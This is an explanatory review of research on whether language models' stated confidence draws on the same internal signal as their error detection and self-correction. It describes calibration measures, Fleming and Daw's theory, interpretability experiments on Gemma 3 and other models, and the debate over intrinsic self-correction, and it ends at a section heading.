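# Whether language models' confidence reports track their error correction

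## What it means for a confidence report to be connected to error correction

When a user asks a language model how sure it is of an answer, it can reply with a number or a phrase. Most deployed models do not expose the probabilities behind their words, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, which is partly why developers rely on these replies. Models can also sometimes find and fix a mistake in their own answer without outside hints. It is an open question whether the confidence report and the correction depend on the same process inside the network or are only correlated. The answer matters to anyone who would use low reported confidence to trigger a second attempt, and to anyone who trains models to report confidence more accurately and hopes they will also get better at checking their answers.

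In a hypothetical case, a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model answers "Sydney" and, when asked how sure it is, writes "80%". The user then tells it to check. The model might judge "Sydney" wrong and write "Canberra", stand by "Sydney", or judge "Sydney" wrong and write "Melbourne".

### Four things in one exchange

The "80%" is the model's stated confidence, which papers also call verbal or verbalized confidence. A second kind of confidence never appears in the text. At every step the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and researchers with access to those numbers can compute a log-probability confidence from the ones it gave to its own answer. For an answer of $n$ tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ as it wrote them, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, take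 the average

$$\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n},$$

so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. Suppose "Sydney" is a single token with a probability of 0.55, while "Canberra" has 0.40 and other towns share the rest. The log-probability confidence is then log 0.55, about −0.60. Nothing in the design of the network makes the model write "55%" when someone asks.

Likelihood and stated confidence can move in opposite directions on the same text. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of question answering in conversation, likelihood rose while stated confidence did not in 172 of 200 pilot cases with Qwen2.5-7B, and in 51 of those stated confidence fell. This is good evidence that the two measures can diverge, but poor evidence of how often they do, because the drop did not carry over to other model families.

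Error detection means that the model judges, without outside feedback, that "Sydney" is wrong. Self-correction means that it replaces the wrong answer with the right one, also without outside feedback. The user's request to check does not count as feedback if the user would also have made it after "Canberra". In the "Melbourne" version, the model detects the error but fails to correct it. Prompting a model to reconsider can also lower accuracy, which can only happen if it gives up right answers. The error-detection paper by Kumaran and colleagues cites earlier work in which a prompt like "are you sure, think again" had this effect.

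Psychologists call all this metacognition and divide it into monitoring, which is assessing one's own performance, and control, which is acting on that assessment. Stated confidence and error detection are forms of monitoring, and self-correction is a form of control. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review, finds no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, so the narrower terms are safer.

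### Why calibration does not settle the question

A model's stated numbers are calibrated if they match its accuracy: of all the answers to which it attaches 80%, four in five are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_b$ by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\bigr|,$$

where $\bar{p}_b$ is the mean confidence in a bin and $\bar{y}_b$ the share of right answers in it. Zero is perfect. The number of bins is a choice; *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen of equal width.

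Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia a hundred times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. It answers "Canberra" eighty times and "Sydney" twenty times, and reports 80% confidence every time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated on this question, because it matches how often the model answers correctly. But it can't help find the twenty mistakes, because the model reports the same number for both cities.

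Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, argue that confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating right from wrong answers to the same question. In their example, a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones right 5% of the time. If it reported 95% confidence in every answer to an easy question and 5% in every answer to a hard one, it would be calibrated, but right and wrong answers to the same question would get the same score. They found a version of this problem in real data. Across nine models and four datasets, they paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. When models rated answers 0 or 1, the ratings had the lowest calibration error of any method tested (0.005, after rescaling) but favoured the right answer in only 52.2% of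 pairs. The probability the model assigned to the token "1" had a higher calibration error, 0.030, but favoured the right answer in 62.3% of pairs. Part of that gap may come from the coarse scale, since two-value scores often tie.

The standard measure for comparisons like this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score $S$ ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with half credit for ties:

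$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^{+} = S^{-}).$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, but the result depends heavily on which cases one pools. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. On the first, nine answers are right and all ten score 1. On the second, one answer is right and all ten score 0. Pooling the questions gives ten right and ten wrong answers, which form 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18 and scores lower in one. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9. Within either question every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

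Real models show a milder form of this. Zhou and colleagues measured token-level certainty, which is related to log-probability confidence, in five reasoning models and averaged it over each response. For every model and every version of the measure, certainty separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, its ability to separate right from wrong answers was close to chance.

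Training can give stated confidence the same property. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models to state, as their confidence, the share of correct answers among ten attempts at a question. Every attempt at a question gets the same target, so the target measures the question's difficulty. The expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still fell from 0.21 to 0.06.

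*CALIBER* (2026) formalizes the distinction. Before any reasoning, a confidence estimate can only be $P(c = 1 \mid x)$, the probability that the model will solve prompt $x$. After the model has reasoned and answered, the estimate can be the probability that this particular answer is right. Only the second kind of estimate can help catch an error like "Sydney". Even a stated number that separates right from wrong answers to one question could come from a separate evaluation that the model doesn't use when checking its work.

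### First-order and second-order confidence

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) presents a theory from decision neuroscience of when a system can catch its own mistakes. In its model, a person must say whether a stimulus moves left ($d = -1$) or right ($d = 1$). The person has noisy internal evidence $X_{\text{act}}$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $d$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and chooses right if it is above zero and left otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the choice was correct, given the information available to the person.

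In a first-order model, $X_{\text{act}}$ supplies the confidence as well. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|X_{\text{act}}|/\sigma^2}}.$$

Fleming and Daw treat error detection as confidence below 0.5, meaning that the other option now looks better. A first-order system's confidence in its choice never falls below 0.5, because evidence in favour of the other option would have led it to choose that option in the first place.

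The error-detection paper by Kumaran and colleagues carries the argument over to language models. Under greedy decoding, where a model always writes its most probable next token, "Sydney" comes out because 0.55 beats 0.40. Anyone who consults the same distribution again as a check finds "Sydney" on top again. The argument is a little weaker than it sounds. The floor of 0.5 belongs to two-way choices; among many towns the winner might have a probability of 0.3, and a rule that flags every winner below 0.5 would catch some errors. But such a rule only marks an answer as doubtful. It has no grounds for preferring "Canberra". (For answers of several tokens there is a further wrinkle, because the best token at each step does not always add up to the most probable whole answer.)

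A second-order model adds a variable, $X_{\text{conf}}$, that has its own noise and correlates with $X_{\text{act}}$ to some degree $\rho$. The system computes its confidence from $X_{\text{conf}}$ and the choice it made, much as an onlooker would judge somebody else's choice. Confidence can now fall below 0.5, for instance when the choice was "left" and $X_{\text{conf}}$ points strongly right. In simulations at about 84% accuracy, Fleming and Daw found the most error detection when $X_{\text{conf}}$ had little noise. As $\rho$ approached 1, the two variables merged and detection disappeared. For language models, Kumaran and colleagues draw an analogy with recall and recognition, since a person may fail to retrieve a fact and still recognise a wrong suggestion as wrong. A network that retrieved "Sydney" might evaluate the finished question and answer by a different computation, which could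 score "Canberra" higher.

In an intermediate case, which Fleming and Daw call postdecisional, $X_{\text{conf}}$ is $X_{\text{act}}$ plus new evidence that arrives after the choice. This kind of system can also detect errors. Catching the "Sydney" error therefore rules out the simplest first-order account, but a model could catch it either through a separate evaluation or just through more processing of the same kind.

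The second-order model predicts that people's confidence separates right from wrong answers better when they report it after choosing than before, because the choice is informative. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models. In mathematics, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence rose from 0.500 before it solved a problem to 0.791 afterwards. However, attempting a problem also reveals how hard it is, so the rise could occur without second-order evaluation. The gains were also modest for factual recall, which includes the Canberra question.

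In people, confidence and error detection seem to go together. Fleming and Daw cite brain recordings by Boldt and Yeung in which the markers of error detection also predicted how confident people were in their correct choices. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) review research on both in *Metacognition in human decision-making* and conclude that both rely on processing after the decision. A language model need not work the same way, and finding out whether it does requires looking inside it.

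### The tools for looking inside

Current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Attention moves information between positions, but it is causal, so information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones. The vector at the first token after "Sydney", usually a newline, can therefore reflect the question and the answer but not a later request for a rating or a check, which makes it a good place to look for a confidence signal. Papers call this position PANL or PA, and Kumaran and colleagues, in their paper on verbal confidence, report that models form such a signal there.

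A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from these vectors. To look for error detection, researchers collect the vector $h$ at the post-answer position for thousands of answers, record whether the model later called each answer wrong, and fit weights $w$ and $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ separates the two groups. If the probe also separates answers it was not trained on, the vectors contain the information, though the network may not use it.

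Activation steering tests whether a model uses a direction $v$ in its activations to produce its confidence report. For example, $v$ can be the average activation vector after high-confidence answers minus the average after low-confidence ones. Researchers replace the activation vector $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ and check whether the reported confidence, such as "80%", rises or falls as they change the strength $\alpha$.

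Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Usually, the experimenter first disrupts the tokens of "Sydney" so that the model can no longer judge the answer, then restores the original vector at one position and one layer. If the judgement returns, that activation was sufficient for it. Mean ablation instead replaces a vector with its average over many inputs, which removes whatever was specific to "Sydney". If the judgement then disappears, the activation was necessary. An activation can be sufficient without being necessary when the network holds the same information elsewhere. This is one of several known weaknesses that make ablations and probes hard to interpret.

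### Three causal structures

Suppose a model answers thousands of trivia questions and corrects itself more often after reporting low confidence than after reporting high. This could happen in at least three ways.

A model's confidence report and its error correction may depend on the same internal state. After answering "Sydney", the model may hold some evaluation of that answer, from which it derives both the "80%" it reports and its verdict when the user asks it to check.

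The confidence report and the corrections could also come from two separate states in the model, which correlate only because both depend on how difficult the question is. For example, the model would report lower confidence and correct itself more often on obscure capitals than on famous ones.

The written report may also cause the correction itself. Once the model has written "80%", every later token can attend to it. In human writing, people who say they are 30% sure often go on to change their minds. A model that has learned this pattern might revise its answer "Sydney" after writing a low number, without evaluating whether that answer is correct.

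| Test | One shared state | Two states that follow difficulty | The written number prompts correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the state behind the report, and keep the number out of the text the model sees when it checks | Report and correction both change | Only the report changes | Only the report changes |
| Overwrite "80%" with "20%" in the text and leave the activations before it alone | Correction stays the same | Correction stays the same | Correction becomes more common |
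| Compare right and wrong answers to one question | Link remains, unless the state holds only difficulty | Link mostly disappears | Link remains while the number is visible |

A real model could combine all three, so we should expect results to be a matter of degree. Steering results could mislead here, because a direction that changes both the report and the correction might be changing two separate states at once.

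Experimenters can easily hide the confidence number from the model when it checks its answer. In the error-detection experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, the model gives its answer and its confidence in one prompt, and the later prompt for the check shows only the question and the answer. The prompt for a new answer does include the model's verdict from the check, "Y" or "N", so that text can still influence the revision.

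*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) gives reason to take that influence seriously. Models changed their minds in 17.2% of cases when they could see their earlier answer and in 33.2% when it was hidden. Plain copying does not explain the difference, because models changed their minds in 74.5% of cases in a control where the visible answer was wrong, against 8.8% in the ordinary visible condition. The models saw an answer rather than a confidence number, so the result is consistent with the third structure but does not confirm it.

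In the training experiment by Jang and colleagues, the loss applied only to the confidence number, which comes after the reasoning and the answer. Yet self-checking, with phrases such as "recalculate", rose from under 1.5% of responses to 20%, and it was most common when the number was low. The written number could not have caused these checks, because they came before it and causal attention lets each token depend only on earlier ones. When the experimenters randomly shuffled the confidence labels, responses became about 49 tokens shorter, losing most of the length that training had added. The content of the labels therefore mattered, which fits the idea that one internal state affects both the number and the checking. But the labels encoded question difficulty, and a model that has become better at registering difficulty might write lower numbers and check more often through two separate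 mechanisms.

### What a shared state would represent

If steering did reveal one state behind both the reported confidence and the correction, we still wouldn't know what that state represents. It might be an estimate of whether "Sydney" is right, or it might be how firmly the model will stand by whatever it wrote. A model that acts on an estimate of correctness will tend to drop "Sydney" and keep "Canberra", while one that acts on commitment will give up either city when its commitment is low.

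Signal detection theory, a framework for judgements under noise, has measures that tell these apart; Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, collect the formulas. Let $H$ be the share of right answers that the model accepts when it checks them, $F$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and $z$ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Then

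$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The criterion $c$ measures its bias toward judging answers "correct" or "incorrect", with negative values favoring "correct".

Suppose a model checks 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and accepts 90 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. Its $d'$ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 and its $c$ is −0.77. Another model accepts 70 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, so its $d'$ is about 1.05 and its $c$ is 0. The two models are almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the first accepts twice as many errors because it is more inclined to accept any answer. If a shared state holds only commitment, steering it should shift $c$ and leave $d'$ roughly unchanged. If the state holds information about correctness, removing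 it should bring $d'$ closer to zero, provided that information isn't also stored elsewhere.

Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that, with this use of $d'$, a change in bias can look like a change in sensitivity. The formula assumes that the evidence for right and wrong answers follows normal distributions with equal variance, which is usually false for judgements about one's own answers. AUROC does not need this assumption, but it also varies with how well the model does the task.

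Some evidence suggests that a model's reported confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes this claim, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reaches a similar view by swapping answers. After the small model Qwen2.5-3B gave a person's occupation as "architect", the experimenters replaced that answer with others, including "politician", "priest" and "board game", and tracked the confidence that followed. They concluded that the circuit behind the confidence number responds to the answer the model has committed to and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is true. If the same circuit also governed correction, turning it down would make the model abandon a correct answer such as "Canberra" about as often as it fixed a wrong one such as "Sydney".

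## Where Gemma 3's stated confidence comes from

Whether a model's confidence report can share an internal state with its corrections depends partly on how the model produces the report. Earlier work on confidence mechanisms studied token probabilities rather than stated confidence. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for last-layer neurons that raise or lower a model's confidence in its next token, in models of up to 7 billion parameters such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. One type, the entropy neuron, has large output weights but hardly favours any token over another. It writes to directions in the residual stream that have almost no effect on the token scores when the final matrix computes them. It works through the step just before that matrix, which rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size. When the neuron adds length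 in one of those directions, the rescaling shrinks the rest of the vector, so all the scores shrink together. For example, if "Sydney" scores 4 and "Canberra" scores 2, the odds between them are $e^2$ to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Halving both scores lowers the odds to about 2.7 to 1, but "Sydney" still scores higher.

In GPT-2 Small, one of these neurons raises the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, when a text repeats itself and the model becomes very confident about what comes next. When the experimenters capped the neuron's activation at its average from before the repetition, entropy fell by up to 70%. A second type, the token frequency neuron, moves predictions towards or away from how common each token is in general. Both types adjust log-probability confidence at the end of the network, but neither explains how a model arrives at "80%" when someone asks for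 a confidence rating.

### Computed on request or stored in advance

In their paper on verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues compare two hypotheses about how a model arrives at the confidence it states. They work mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer open-weight model from Google DeepMind, their employer. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, by looking back at the question and answer from the last token before its reply. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model automatically evaluates its answer, stores the result just after the answer, and retrieves it if asked for its confidence.

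Gemma first answered questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and got 77.4% of them right. In the main experiment, the prompt showed a question and Gemma's answer, then a newline, then a request to rate the answer in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. We call the position of the prompt's last token, a colon, the report position because the rating comes directly from the vector there. The ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

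Because attention is causal, the vector at the newline after the answer is the same whether the newline is followed by a request for a rating, a request for a translation or nothing. If the just-in-time hypothesis is right, this vector may hold information about the answer, but no confidence signal that an experimenter could increase or decrease.

"In advance" needs a small qualification. The prompt opens by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer, and the post-answer position has access to that opening sentence, which might itself prompt some evaluation. Gemma had also produced its answers under a different prompt, which put the confidence instructions first. The experiments therefore show what the model computes when it reads its own answer without first being asked for a rating. This is close to, but not quite the same as, what it computes when writing an answer.

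### Steering, restoring and removing the signal

To build a steering direction, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations for 25 answers Gemma had rated most confidently and subtracted the average for the 25 it had rated least confidently. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction does not simply separate right from wrong. They scaled the direction to 3% of the length of the residual vector. On 200 questions, they added two or five times that amount at one position and one layer at a time.

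Steering at the post-answer position pushed ratings up or down from a baseline of 0.55, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the report position the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35, as expected if the signal travels from the post-answer position to the report position. Steering the token right after the post-answer position had no effect, although that token has access to the same question and answer. Steering the first answer token had no effect either. Steering the last answer token did change ratings, but the experimenters left it out of later tests because it is part of the answer, and changing it might change the answer's meaning.

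Steering shows that the model uses the direction, but not how much of the rating depends on it. For the patching experiment, the experimenters took 200 high-confidence trials and replaced the answer tokens, as they enter the network, with averages over 100 other trials. Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest class. They then put the original vector back at a single position and layer, left the damage everywhere else, and measured

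$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%,$$

where $M$ is the confidence. At layer 25, the post-answer position recovered 24.3% and the token after it −1.4%. For a rating that had dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, a recovery of 24.3% would bring it back to about 0.27. Restoring the report position in late layers recovered almost everything, but that is close to guaranteed, because the reply comes straight from that vector.

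The experimenters tested the reverse with mean ablation, replacing one vector in each of 400 trials with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This average does not necessarily represent medium confidence, so they measured how often the rating changed and how much the model's preference for its original rating shrank. Ablating the post-answer position partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Ablating the report position did so from about layer 30, and ablating the control token had no effect.

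Any of these interventions could give misleading results if it pushed the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Kumaran and colleagues compared the altered vectors with the natural variation between trials and report that the vectors stayed within it. Their figures support this for patching, ablation and the weaker steering, but not for the stronger steering. At the post-answer position, the stronger steering produced vectors with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.992 to 0.994, while 95% of natural pairs were above 0.998. However, the control token moved about as far from its usual state and the ratings did not change, so general disruption is a poor explanation of the results.

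### Swapping the signal between questions

The post-answer vector might hold the answer itself, and a later step might work out the rating from it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues moved post-answer vectors from one trial (the donor) to another (the recipient), leaving the recipient's question and answer text unchanged. They used 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence recipients. Each recipient was run once with a vector from a high-confidence donor and once with a vector from a low-confidence donor. Donors and recipients were closely matched in question and answer length.

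Donors with the opposite confidence moved the rating towards their own level, beyond any disruption from donors with the same confidence. This effect peaked at layer 26 and did not appear at the control token. Foreign content alone should not produce the difference, because both kinds of donor bring it in and should therefore disrupt the rating about equally.

This is strong evidence that the vector doesn't hold only the particular answer. But high-confidence and low-confidence trials also come from different questions, and a vector that registered only how obscure the question was could produce the same shifts. The patching experiment suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because it scrambled only the answer and the rating still fell to the bottom of the scale. It isn't conclusive, since a model whose ordinary ratings mostly depend on the question might still reasonably rate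 a scrambled answer low.

### The route from answer to report

Attention blocking zeroes the attention from one position to another in chosen layers, so that information can't pass directly between them. Kumaran and colleagues first blocked attention from the report position to the question and the answer. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked attention to the control token. This counts against the just-in-time hypothesis. But blocking attention from the report position to the post-answer position had no effect either, which the rival hypothesis does not easily explain.

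They suspected that the instructions in the ten-class prompt were relaying the stored signal, because more than a hundred tokens lie between the answer and the report, and any of them could pick up the signal and pass it on. To test this, they wrote a minimal prompt that asks for a single digit from 0 to 9 almost immediately after the answer, and blocked attention in windows of 12 layers on 500 trials.

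| Attention blocked | Prompt | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| From the report position to the question and answer | Both | About 10%, same as control |
| From the report position to the post-answer position | Ten classes | Same as control |
| From the report position to the post-answer position | Minimal | About 21%, peak at layers 30–36 |
| From the post-answer position to the answer | Minimal | About 20%, peak at layers 22–28 |
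| From all later tokens to the post-answer position | Ten classes | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the last answer token | Ten classes | 50% |
| The same, but sparing the post-answer position | Ten classes | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the whole answer | Ten classes | 70% |
| The same, but sparing the post-answer position | Ten classes | 40% |

With the minimal prompt, the order of the layers is consistent with a signal that passes from the answer to the post-answer position and then to the report. The effects are modest. The share of ratings that changed was about eleven percentage points higher when the second step was blocked than in the control.

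Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their results rule out just-in-time computation. The evidence is good for the report position itself, although they caution that blocking cannot detect information that moved at earlier layers. But with the ten-class prompt, 40% of ratings still changed when only the post-answer position could attend to the answer, so some other tokens must normally attend to it directly. Those tokens include the instructions, which come after the request has begun. Part of the evaluation could therefore take place there, after the post-answer position but before the report.

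### What the stored signal contains

A first-order account, in which one signal both selects the answer and supplies the confidence, predicts that ratings should follow the token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues computed six log-probability measures for each answer: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance over its tokens, and the values for its first and last tokens. Together these explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence. The experimenters then added the post-answer activations to the regression and calculated

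$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-prob}}.$$

At layer 40, the activations explained a further 38% of the variance, bringing the total to about 48%. The figure depends on how one fits the probe. In a separate analysis that used a penalty on large weights tuned for another position, post-answer activations alone explained about 75%. In both analyses, the log-probability measures account for little of the variance the probe explains.

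The paper describes the signal as a richer evaluation of the answer. Gemma's stated confidence draws on something other than the log-probabilities, but on this dataset it was slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the answer's mean log-probability.

One could also object that the six measures describe only the answer Gemma gave and leave out how close the runner-up came, which a first-order system could also use. Tests at the colon just before the answer partly meet this objection, because the vector there produces the probabilities for all candidate first tokens, such as "Sydney" and "Canberra". Steering, patching and ablation at the colon did not change the rating, while the same interventions at the post-answer position did so on the same trials. A probe at the colon explained about 20% of the variance in ratings, against about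 75% at the post-answer position. Gemma therefore has some relevant information before it answers but seems to make little use of it when reporting its confidence.

These null effects are evidence against the simplest first-order account. They don't test every version of it, because the model chooses only the first token of the answer at the colon. It chooses each later token at the answer token before it, and steering did work at the last answer token.

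The gap between the two probes also suggests that Gemma's stated confidence depends mostly on its answer, rather than on how hard the question is. At the colon, Gemma has the full question but no answer, so any estimate there is what *CALIBER* calls question-conditioned. If stated confidence mostly reflected difficulty, a probe at the colon should recover much of it, but the result there is weak. However, a few more tokens of processing might also sharpen an estimate of difficulty, which could explain part of the gap.

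Probes could decode both confidence and correctness at many positions, including the control token, where no intervention had any effect. Probes alone would therefore have been misleading about where the model stores its confidence. The post-answer position stands out because intervening there changes the confidence the model reports. It also plays a part in error detection, so what it represents matters for self-correction. The experiments so far don't establish whether it represents the correctness of an answer or the model's commitment to it.

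### Other models, other tasks and an exception

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main interventions with a prompt for a number from 0 to 100, and with Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another developer. The post-answer position again had effects that the control token lacked, though steering was weaker in Qwen. The pattern also held for Gemma on BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems of which it solved 40.2%, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. On MMLU, the swaps worked mainly in one direction, with high-confidence donors raising low ratings. The researchers attributed this to the scarcity of low ratings on that test. That may be right, but high ratings had plenty of room to fall, so this result is weaker support than the one from TriviaQA.

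Magistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning before its final answer. For the patching test, the experimenters scrambled the question, the reasoning and the answer. Restoring the post-answer vector still brought back a substantial part of the rating, and swaps shifted ratings towards the donor's level. But ablating the post-answer position had no more effect than ablating the control token.

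The activation was sufficient for part of the rating but not necessary for it. This may be because the end of the reasoning also carries information about confidence. Probes could read confidence more easily as the reasoning went on, and about as well at its last token as at the post-answer position. If one copy was removed, the report position could presumably use the other. This explanation is plausible but untested, because probes also succeeded at positions that turned out not to affect the rating. Ablating the end of the reasoning and the post-answer position together would test it directly.

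Redundancy might also explain why recovery in Gemma was only partial. The experimenters restored one position at one layer while the scrambled answer still affected every other position, so the 24.3% recovery may understate how much of the rating normally passes through the post-answer position. Alternatively, most of the rating might come from elsewhere, such as the instruction tokens that attend directly to the answer. Kumaran and colleagues regard cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism but not the only one. Their results show convincingly that the mechanism exists, but its dominance is harder to justify from a quarter of the effect. Testing that would require restoring several positions and layers at once. They also didn't identify the attention heads that retrieve the signal, or test whether small changes in wording, or an instruction to sound uncertain, would change the signal or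 only how it is expressed.

### Do uncertainty and factual recall share circuits?

An earlier study of eight models seems at first to conflict with this. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded that a model's uncertainty largely arises in the same parts of the network as its answers. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets, mostly of factual questions.

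Teplica and colleagues measured uncertainty with a probe for P(IK), "the probability that I know". They had each model answer every question 32 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained the probe to predict this share from the last-layer vector at the final token before the answer. The models never stated any confidence, and the researchers left that to future work.

In their main test, a form of activation patching, they zeroed the tokens that name the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View" in a question about who owns it. They then restored the network's original activations one location at a time. At each location $\ell$ they recorded the model's probability $m$ for the correct first token and the probe's output $p$. If the same parts of the network support both, the two should recover in proportion:

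$$\frac{\hat{m}_{\text{restored}}(\ell) - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}(\ell) - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

This prediction usually explained more than 60% of the variance in $m$. It beat predictions from randomly shuffled locations, at the 5% significance level, in 403 of 414 combinations of model and question. The exceptions included the question about Google Street View, where restoring the token "Google" lowered the probability of the correct answer, "Google", but raised the probe's certainty.

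Teplica and colleagues also replaced the output of whole layers with zeros and compared the drop in accuracy with the change in the probe's output. The agreement was weaker here, with a median $R^2$ of 0.33. For some combinations of model and dataset, $R^2$ was negative, meaning the prediction was worse than guessing the average. The match was still better than with shuffled layers in 36 of 38 combinations, but that is an easy standard to meet. In a third test, they removed random sets of layers and used regression to estimate each layer's contribution to accuracy and to the probe's output. The two contributions were again related, with $R^2$ between 0.06 and 0.53.

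Some of this overlap follows from the experiment's design. The probe learned to predict accuracy, and it takes as input the same vector that produces the first token of the answer. Damage upstream of that vector will tend to affect both the probe's prediction and the answer. As the paper acknowledges, zeroing an early or late layer can also disrupt a model's language in general.

The probe's position largely resolves the apparent conflict with Kumaran and colleagues. It corresponds to the colon before the answer, where interventions in Gemma left stated confidence unchanged. The probe's estimate is therefore based on the question, while stated confidence concerns an answer that already exists. A model could form the first estimate with the mechanisms it uses for recall and base its report on a later evaluation of the answer. The two studies also divide the network differently. Teplica and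 colleagues mostly compare layers, but a transformer applies the same layers at every position, so a layer that helps retrieve "Sydney" might also help evaluate it one token later.

The conflict would be real if stated confidence relied on the recall circuit. *Wired for Overconfidence* compares the circuits for the confidence rating and the answer in Qwen2.5-3B, using the same attribution method and questions for both. The two circuits shared only three of their ten most important components. This supports a separation between recalling an answer and rating it, but the comparison covers one small model and only wrong answers whose high ratings fell sharply when the correct answer replaced them. The confidence circuit also consists mainly of components that write the rating at the report position, so its small overlap with the recall circuit is weak evidence about how the model forms the signal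 after the answer.

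## Whether the same signal detects and corrects wrong trivia answers

In Gemma, the vector at the post-answer position affects how much confidence the model reports. Kumaran and colleagues, in their paper on error detection, ask whether the same vector also helps the model detect wrong answers and find better ones. For each question in their experiment, the model rates its confidence, then checks its answer, then answers again.

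### Can models correct themselves at all?

Researchers have debated for several years whether language models can self-correct. In some early methods, a model criticised its own answer and rewrote it, which seemed to improve accuracy. Huang and colleagues (2024) then found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field and argued that impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations had led researchers to overstate the effect. Critics also pointed out that some of the reported gains depended on access to the correct answers, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*

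Evidence as of 2026 suggests that how well models correct their own answers depends on the task. Stav and colleagues had five models revisit their answers and found the largest gains on satisfiability puzzles, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. A second attempt removed about 66% of the errors on average and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of puzzles. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Net accuracy doesn't show these opposing changes, so Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separately measure how well a model keeps its right answers and how well it fixes its wrong ones.

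Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* They tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 709 mathematics questions with four options each. The models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, yet accuracy barely changed. Tao and colleagues conclude that revision is effectively generating a new answer, because a model gains no new information about the truth by rereading its own answer. Their argument would hold for an ideal reasoner that had already drawn every possible conclusion from the question. But a real network does a limited amount of computation for each answer, so a second pass can reach conclusions the first missed, as it did on the satisfiability puzzles.

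### Answer, check and answer again

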